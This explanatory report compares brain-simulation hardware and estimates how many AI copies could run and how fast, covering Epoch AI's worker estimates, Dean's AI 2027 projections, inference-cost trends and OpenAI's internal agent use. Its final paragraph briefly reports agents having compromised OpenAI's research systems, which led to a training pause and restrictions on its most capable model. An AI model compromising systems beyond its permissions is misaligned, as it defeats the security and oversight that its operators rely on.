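| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square millimetre of cortex | 77,000 | 300 million | Points | 4 Graphcore chips | 0.044 |
| Rat-scale cortex | 58 million | 460 billion | Points | IBM Blue Gene/L | 65 |
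| Large spiking network | 1.9 billion | 11 trillion | Points | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments each | Fugaku | 32 |
| Human-scale brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Points | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

The K computer took 41 minutes to simulate one second of network activity. Multiplying each network's number of synapses by its simulation speed relative to real time gives 4.5 billion for the K computer and 6.8 billion for the four Graphcore chips. The Graphcore system did more work by this measure because its whole network fits in fast memory close to the cores. Storing 100 trillion synapses the same way would take 1.3 million Graphcore chips, and communication between them would be a much bigger problem.

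The mouse cortex simulation, which a Japanese and American team presented in November 2025, is the most detailed of the five. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, told GeekWire (2025) that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. He thinks a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. If each neuron took as much computing time as in the mouse simulation, simulating one second of macaque brain activity would take about six hours.

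This run also provides a rough check on Sandberg and Bostrom's second figure. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the run. At 32 seconds of computing per simulated second, that comes to 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per neuron for each simulated second. Simulating 86 billion neurons in real time at that rate would require 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about a fifth of the roadmap's 10^22.

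But Fugaku was running at less than 2% of its speed on the standard supercomputer test. At the same efficiency, simulating a human brain in real time would require a machine that scores above 10^23 FLOP/s on that test, about 60,000 times LineShine's score. The estimate is crude, because human and mouse neurons differ and most neurons in the human brain are small cells in the cerebellum.

Feng and colleagues ran the human-scale simulation themselves. An earlier project reached 86 billion neurons in 2024, but with 47.8 trillion synapses. The main stage of the new simulation took about 2,900 seconds of computing. The paper doesn't state how much brain activity this covered, so the run shows that LineShine can hold and process such a network, but not how close the simulation is to real time.

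It sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the processors' peak. LineShine reaches slightly less, 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, on HPCG, a standard test with scattered memory accesses. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* points out that the designers of most supercomputers have put arithmetic speed ahead of the memory and bandwidth that brain simulations need.

Small messages also leave much of the network's capacity unused. The average message in this simulation is 357 bytes, but the links approach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. Each of the program's 295,000 processes must also communicate with about 19,000 others. Feng and colleagues bundle messages that are going the same way and send urgent ones first. A spike typically takes effect 76 steps after the neuron fires, so most messages can travel while the processors compute. Their method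 improved performance by 59 to 262% over standard communication software, depending on the test.

Memory limits the size of the network. Researchers estimated in 2025 that Leonardo Booster, an Italian supercomputer with 3,456 nodes, could hold only about a tenth of the human cortex's connections, according to Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer* (2026). Feng and colleagues' software can avoid storing synapses by regenerating a neuron's connections from the same random seed each time that neuron fires. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 22% of the original in a smaller test. The method works only for random connections that never change, so a simulation that learned, or that used the wiring of a real brain, would have to store its synapses.

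### Why neuron counts are not enough

Feng and colleagues had no map of the brain's synapses, so they used MRI scans to divide the brain into about 20,000 small regions. They gave each region a number of neurons based on its volume of grey matter and connected the neurons at random, with probabilities based on the scans. The network has roughly as many neurons as a human brain, but its individual connections don't match those in anyone's brain. The researchers also acknowledge a mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and real brain scans.

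The mouse model has better data on individual cells, but its connections can't change and it has only crude sensory input. It also leaves out the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a model can run successfully and still be incomplete or wrong.

None of the simulations in the table performed a task that a mouse or a person can do. Their real-time factors measure how fast a particular set of equations ran, and those equations might require far more or far less computation than intelligent behaviour does.

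The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* separates simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from emulation, which must produce them through the same internal processes. At a minimum, a brain emulation needs nearly all the brain's neurons, an accurate map of their synapses, and different cell types. It can use point neurons but must work on the timescale of spikes.

The nematode worm *C. elegans* shows that speed is not the main obstacle. It has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since the 1980s. Simulating all of them with the Hodgkin–Huxley model from Carlsmith's high estimate would take about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which a laptop can easily supply. Yet an essay accompanying the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* acknowledges the sceptics' objection that nobody has built a convincing digital worm. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate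 nematode brains* proposes testing whether a simulated worm reacts as a real one would to a poke or a flash of light, and whether it keeps behaving like a worm over time.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains that researchers can't turn even a perfect scan of a brain's wiring into a working model without the rules by which neurons respond and change. In 2024, scientists published a map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Google has since mapped the brain and central nervous system of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. But the 2025 report found that nobody had recorded the activity of any animal's entire brain at the level of single neurons.

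Slow simulations make it harder to find the missing rules. Learning takes minutes or hours, and *Constructing Neuronal Network Models in Massively Parallel Environments* notes that brain-scale simulations have been too slow to study it. Simulating one hour of learning would take 32 hours at the mouse model's speed and more than three months at the K computer's. Faster hardware would help researchers test ideas about learning, but it can't replace measurements from living brains.

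The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It describes faithful models of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and small fish, as increasingly plausible, perhaps within a decade and for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human brain emulation is probably a few decades away.

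## Forecasts of how many AI systems could run, and how fast

Since a human brain emulation is probably decades away, forecasts of an AI workforce mostly assume that the workers will be language models. Forecasters take a stock of chips, estimate how many tokens a second it can generate, and divide by what one worker needs:

number of workers = total tokens per second / tokens per second for one human-equivalent worker

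The numerator depends on the chips, the model and how the operator runs it, while the denominator depends on the measure of human speed. The measures compared earlier range from 1.3 to 280 tokens a second, so two forecasters who agree about the world's chips can still differ 200-fold in their estimates of the number of workers.

A worker in this sense also differs from a running copy of a model. One copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, at its standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, generates 4.7 million tokens in 24 hours. That is the work of 19 people if a person's thinking amounts to 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day, or of 0.6 to 6 people if the conversion is based on GPT-5's token use on METR's software tasks.

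### Seven million digital workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI applied this method to OpenAI and GPT-5. It estimated GPT-5's daily output in two ways.

Epoch AI inferred from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s and used 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. At 5 to 30% of their peak speed, these chips could perform around 10^25 FLOP a day. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters and so needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. That gives very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

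Epoch AI's other estimate started from usage. ChatGPT probably sent around 4 billion messages a day, and Epoch AI assumed 4,000 tokens for each. Adding a quarter for software developers who use the model directly brings the total to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

The number of workers then depends on how many tokens make a workday:

| Basis for one eight-hour workday | Tokens | Workers |
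|---|---|---|
| Human thought at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR's tasks, if GPT-5 needs 100,000 tokens per human hour | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR's tasks, if GPT-5 needs 1 million tokens per human hour | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Both methods combined | – | 7 million |

Epoch AI's main estimate is the 7 million in the last row, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The 80 million figure comes from treating each GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought. Epoch AI also mentions "tens of millions of workers", but that phrase refers to people whose jobs cheap AI might affect.

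The middle of the METR range on a logarithmic scale is 7.6 million, almost the same as the combined median, so the thinking-speed method seems to have widened the interval more than it raised the estimate.

These workers can do only the tasks that GPT-5 can do, but they do them cheaply. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with a software engineer.

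### Why counting brains gives 100,000

A common alternative is to divide the computing power of the same chips by that of a human brain. Performing 10^25 FLOP in a day takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that is enough to match about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

Epoch AI describes the figure of 116,000 brains as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million workers is only about 60 times larger. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of around 50 million. The 7 million also work only eight hours a day, while the 116,000 brains run around the clock, so they could cover three shifts and equal about 350,000 workers. On equal hours, the gap is a factor of 20.

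The rest of the gap comes from how much computation each method allows for a day's work. Eight hours at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI's figures imply that GPT-5 would use between 8 × 10^16 and 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP for a day's work on METR's tasks, or 6 to 360 times less. Carlsmith's figure also covers seeing and moving, so 100,000 is a poor estimate of how many workers OpenAI could run for tasks that a language model can already do.

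### Reusing the training computer

Several well-known forecasts assume that the chips used to train a model will then run copies of it. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, started with a figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4. Spread over 115 days, that is 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Davidson estimated that GPT-4 needs 10^12 FLOP per token, so the same chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. He expected each new generation to use 100 times as much compute for training but only 10 times as much per token. The number of copies would then grow tenfold per generation, to 30 million for GPT-6.

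Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, estimated that perhaps 100 million human-equivalents could run, assuming that the cost per token stays flat and that a person thinks at only 100 tokens a minute. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected computing clusters in about 2027 to run millions of copies of a model at 10 to 100 times human speed.

The assumption about cost per token matters enormously. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about the largest run that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030, in 100 days. It must own chips that perform 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The table shows how many human-equivalents those chips could run:

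| Computation for one human-equivalent | FLOP/s each | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens a second, cost per token the same as GPT-4's | 10^13 | 2.3 billion |
| Byrnes's upper limit for a brain | 10^14 | 230 million |
| 10 tokens a second, cost per token growing as Davidson assumed | 8 × 10^14 | 28 million |
| Carlsmith's central figure for a brain | 10^15 | 23 million |
| 10 tokens a second, cost per token growing as fast as training compute | 7 × 10^16 | 350,000 |

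Byrnes has objected to estimating the number of AI systems from the capacity of the training computer, because a company whose AI could do any remote job would earn so much per chip that it could outbid everyone else for rented computing, until most of the world's chips were running AGI. Leaks or rival developers would have the same effect. But cloud providers have sold much of their capacity in long contracts, and a government might forbid running such a model on outside machines. The training computer is therefore a reasonable basis for estimates covering the first months after AGI, but probably not later years.

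### More copies or faster ones

None of these totals measures how fast each copy runs. An operator can divide the same chips among many slow copies or a few fast ones, and Dean works through both extremes in the hardware supplement to AI 2027. Dean's example uses 1,000 chips of a type that a leading company might design in 2027, each with 17.8 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB/s. The model has 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, so its weights take up 5 TB.

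| | As many copies as possible | Very fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing one set of weights | 1 | 10 |
| Requests in each batch | 440 | 10 |
| Data read per step (TB) | 16 | 5.3 |
| Copies running at once | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second in total | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

Smaller batches reduce total output by a factor of 15, since each copy runs 30 times as fast but there are only 1/440 as many copies.

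For the fast arrangement, Dean assumes that the ten chips exchange data without delay. If each of the model's 250 layers needs two all-reduces at 2.4 microseconds each, roughly the time Shen and colleagues measured on real hardware, communication would add 1.2 milliseconds to each 0.74-millisecond step. The speed would fall to about 515 tokens a second, with no gain in the number of copies.

The estimate for the many-copies arrangement has a different problem, which is that Dean calculates only the memory traffic. If every token used all 10 trillion parameters, generating 19.8 million tokens a second would take 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, the entire peak speed of these chips in 4-bit arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model would need less. Dean also assumes only 20,000 tokens of context per copy. Agents often need far more, but better compression of the cache may make up for this. Dean allows 25 GB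 of cache per copy, and according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the cache of the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6 takes about 35 KB per token. At that rate, a context of 262,000 tokens would fit in about 9 GB.

Whether it is more useful to run more copies of an AI system or to run each copy faster depends on the work. A company can divide a million separate customer enquiries among many copies, and it gains nothing from answering each one in a tenth of a second. Extra copies help little with a long proof in which every step depends on the last.

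Running more copies of an AI system does not always increase their combined output, because copies that have to agree can hinder one another. Bug.hr's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports a study by researchers from NTT Research and Harvard in which each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to identify the country. The agents exchanged guesses until at least 85% of them agreed for three rounds or they reached the step limit. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. The study used a single artificial game, so the best group size of 16 can't be generalized to other tasks.

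### A million copies at 50 times human speed

AI 2027 combines large numbers with high speed. In Dean's summary, a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second, by the end of 2027. It would use 6% of its computing power for this. Dean's detailed table is more modest:

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second each | Parameters |
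|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion |

At three quarters of a word per token, 430 tokens a second is about 320 words a second, or 32 times Dean's figure for human speed. The million copies in the summary would generate 667 million tokens a second in total, and the 600,000 copies in the table would generate 258 million. Dean attributes the higher figure to progress in algorithms by the end of the year.

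The table's version is more plausible than the summary's. Dean assigns the equivalent of a million H100s to running these AIs, which gives a peak of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. If the model uses all its 2 trillion parameters for each token, the table's version requires 26% of that peak and the summary's requires 67%. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips reached 5 to 30% of their peak. The table's version is therefore ambitious but possible, while the summary's would require a smaller model, sparse weights or unusually efficient software.

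Dean's projections of hardware growth have held up well so far. Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's to grow 3.4-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. The amount of computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

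OpenAI's Ultrafast mode produces up to about 560 words a second, more than the 500 in Dean's summary, so the projected speeds have arrived early. However, supplying a few streams at that speed is much easier than supplying a million.

The chip that Dean imagined doesn't exist. It would have as much bandwidth as 47 of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips and as much memory as 82, so matching the bandwidth of the 10,000 chips in the forecast would take about 470,000 Jalapeños. Spreading a model over that many more chips also adds delay, which makes the forecast's high speeds harder to reach than its totals.

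AI research ability is behind Dean's schedule. Dean's table lists a superhuman coder in early 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher in the third quarter of that year. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

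### The world's supply of tokens

Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's AI chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a model that scores about as well as GPT-5 did in 2025. The calculation covers the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and requires that each user get at least 35 tokens a second.

For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a rack of 72 GB200s serving B users at once needs 1.5 × B milliseconds for arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds for memory traffic. These times are equal at about 869 users, which is the critical batch size for this rack.

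Epoch AI then compared its model with 111 benchmark runs. The model fit best when it assumed that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per step. With these corrections, the estimate is about 400,000 tokens a second per rack, or about 20 billion a second for all 48,000 racks.

Longer inputs reduce the total drastically. Dividing Epoch AI's results by two of the measures of human speed gives these numbers of workers:

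| Input tokens per 1,000 of output | Tokens per second | Workers at GPT-5's rate on METR's tasks | Workers at 380 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 71 to 710 million | 2.4 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 21 to 210 million | 710 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 1.8 to 18 million | 60 million |

These workers run around the clock, so each could cover three human shifts. The middle row is probably the best guide to coding agents, because requests in the AA-AgentPerf benchmark average about 27,000 tokens, according to NVIDIA. The bottom row may be too pessimistic, because Epoch AI treated every request as new, so the chips had to process all 128,000 tokens for each 1,000 they generated. An agent that keeps its cache between steps avoids most of that work.

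Epoch AI expected the total computing capacity of AI chips to grow 3.4-fold a year, but Li estimates that it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for that estimate. It adds that the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 had 3.3 times the capacity of those sold a year earlier, so the total should grow more slowly from now on.

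In the most recent forecast, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many GB300-class chips manufacturers could build. They found that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion. Li and Bye warn that some of the chips may sit unused until there are data centres to house them.

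Even with supply on this scale, agents may still be expensive to hire. Figures collected by Epoch AI show that Google and the industry as a whole processed about ten times as many tokens as a year before. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including roughly a million output tokens per person per day, and some engineers at Apple could spend $300 a day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as these employees, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. At the longest contexts, the chips in Epoch AI's calculation might not be able to supply that many.

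### What OpenAI's own researchers use

OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. OpenAI also reported that the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

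OpenAI doesn't give the number of researchers, but even a generous guess implies far fewer agents than AI 2027's forecast. Epoch AI estimates that all the frontier laboratories together have roughly 10,000 employees. If OpenAI's research organisation alone had that many, 3.1 agent-workdays each would mean about 10,000 agents running at any moment, compared with the 300,000 in Dean's forecast for early 2027.

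The gap could close quickly. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, it would grow about 32-fold in five months. But spending can also rise because researchers switch to more expensive models or longer contexts, so it may grow faster than the number of agents.

An agent-workday measures time rather than work, so the same tasks would take fewer agent-workdays if OpenAI moved its agents to a service that was twice as fast. Token use is a better basis for comparison. Epoch AI calculated that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens, along with the associated input, at the price of Claude Opus 4.7. If OpenAI's prices are similar, $600 buys 10 million, about as many as GPT-5 would have used for 1 to 12 workdays on METR's tasks. The median researcher may therefore have had the equivalent of 1 to 12 extra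 workers.

### How many tokens equal an hour of work

The range from 1 to 12 comes from the main dispute about these forecasts, which is how to convert tokens into labour. Counting words of thought gives large workforce estimates. This method may underestimate the labour done in translation, where GPT-5 needs few tokens, but on a hard bug it counts every extra token a model writes as extra labour.

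Using finished tasks avoids this error, but METR's tasks are all software tasks with a clear end. Much office work is deciding what to do next, remembering what a colleague said last month, or noticing that an assignment makes no sense. Nobody has measured how many tokens those take, and if a model can't do them at all, there is no rate for converting its tokens into human work. Epoch AI replies that its estimate covers only the tasks AI can perform, and that it will describe more of the economy as models improve. That is fair, but it means "7 million workers" measures capacity for certain tasks and can't be added to the number of people in the labour force.

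### Do newer models need more for each task?

The conversion also changes with every new model. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that rising inference costs will hold back the use of AI. *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (gu-log, 2026) summarises his argument that developers pay for training once and can share the cost among all users, but every request needs its own inference. If harder problems require more thinking, each AI worker that can solve them will need more chips. Claude Fable 5.1 used 69% more tokens than its predecessor on the same tests, which is consistent with this.

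Epoch AI replies that the cost of any given ability falls very fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science test. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score less than 18 months later. It cost $0.0004 a question, which *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes as a roughly 725-fold decline.

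Roodman counts dollars per question, so the figure already includes any extra tokens a newer model writes. Each year, a company with a constant budget could run 13 times as many workers of the same ability as the year before. But prices also reflect profit margins, so the number of workers that a fixed set of chips can run may not grow as fast.

How fast prices fall depends on the test and on how long ago the score was first reached. The decline averaged 66% a quarter at first and 32% after two years, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, which is equivalent to 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a 5- to 10-fold decline a year and cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but 3.2-fold on another. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*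 notes that a multiple-choice science test doesn't cover everything AI does.

All of this is compatible with Ord's argument, which is about the hardest tasks AI can do at any given time. *The Price of Progress* finds that much of the improvement in top scores came from models that cost more to run.

Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, tested whether AI progress depends on ever higher spending per hour of human work. It compared the cost of AI and human labour on longer and longer tasks, counted a success only if the AI cost less than a fixed fraction of what the human did, and repeated the analysis with several limits. The length of task that AI could complete doubled at a similar rate under each limit, about every three months even under the strictest. This is good evidence that progress doesn't depend on rising spending. But Redwood Research acknowledges that the AIs may have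 succeeded mostly on tasks that were cheap for their length, which would make the average task look cheaper than it is.

### What faster thinking can't hurry

A large, fast workforce of AI researchers could still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to run. Dean's forecast accounts for this. It predicts that by late 2027 the leading company will use only 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments, because more researchers would leave too few chips for testing their ideas.

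Dean nevertheless expects AI research to go four times as fast in early 2027, when the copies think at around 20 times human speed. By Amdahl's law, if faster thinking were the only change, it would have to speed up 79% of the original research time. For the end of the year, Dean gives a research speedup of 2,000. Thinking 50 times as fast could speed up research by at most a factor of 50, even with no waiting, so another factor of 40 or more would have to come from working in parallel and better ideas. Dean assumes vastly superintelligent researchers by then, who would presumably waste fewer experiments. If their ideas are only as good as people's, the research speedup should be well below 50.

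OpenAI's report has evidence for both sides. Besides speeding up coding, agents have become so good at fixing the company's research software that several teams saw fewer people come to their help sessions, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. Agents therefore remove some of the waiting by taking over work that others were waiting for. But OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown, so not all the extra experiments were due to agents.

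People still made most of the important choices. Of the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI says the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with its figures for code and experiments, and the least automatable tasks will become the bottleneck. An agent working 50 times as fast would reach each point where it needs human help in a fiftieth of the time, but would still wait just as long for an answer.

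Some delays are deliberate. After discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security. In August it restricted Astra, its most capable model, to more secure systems, and the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the company's total use of computing power fell only slightly.
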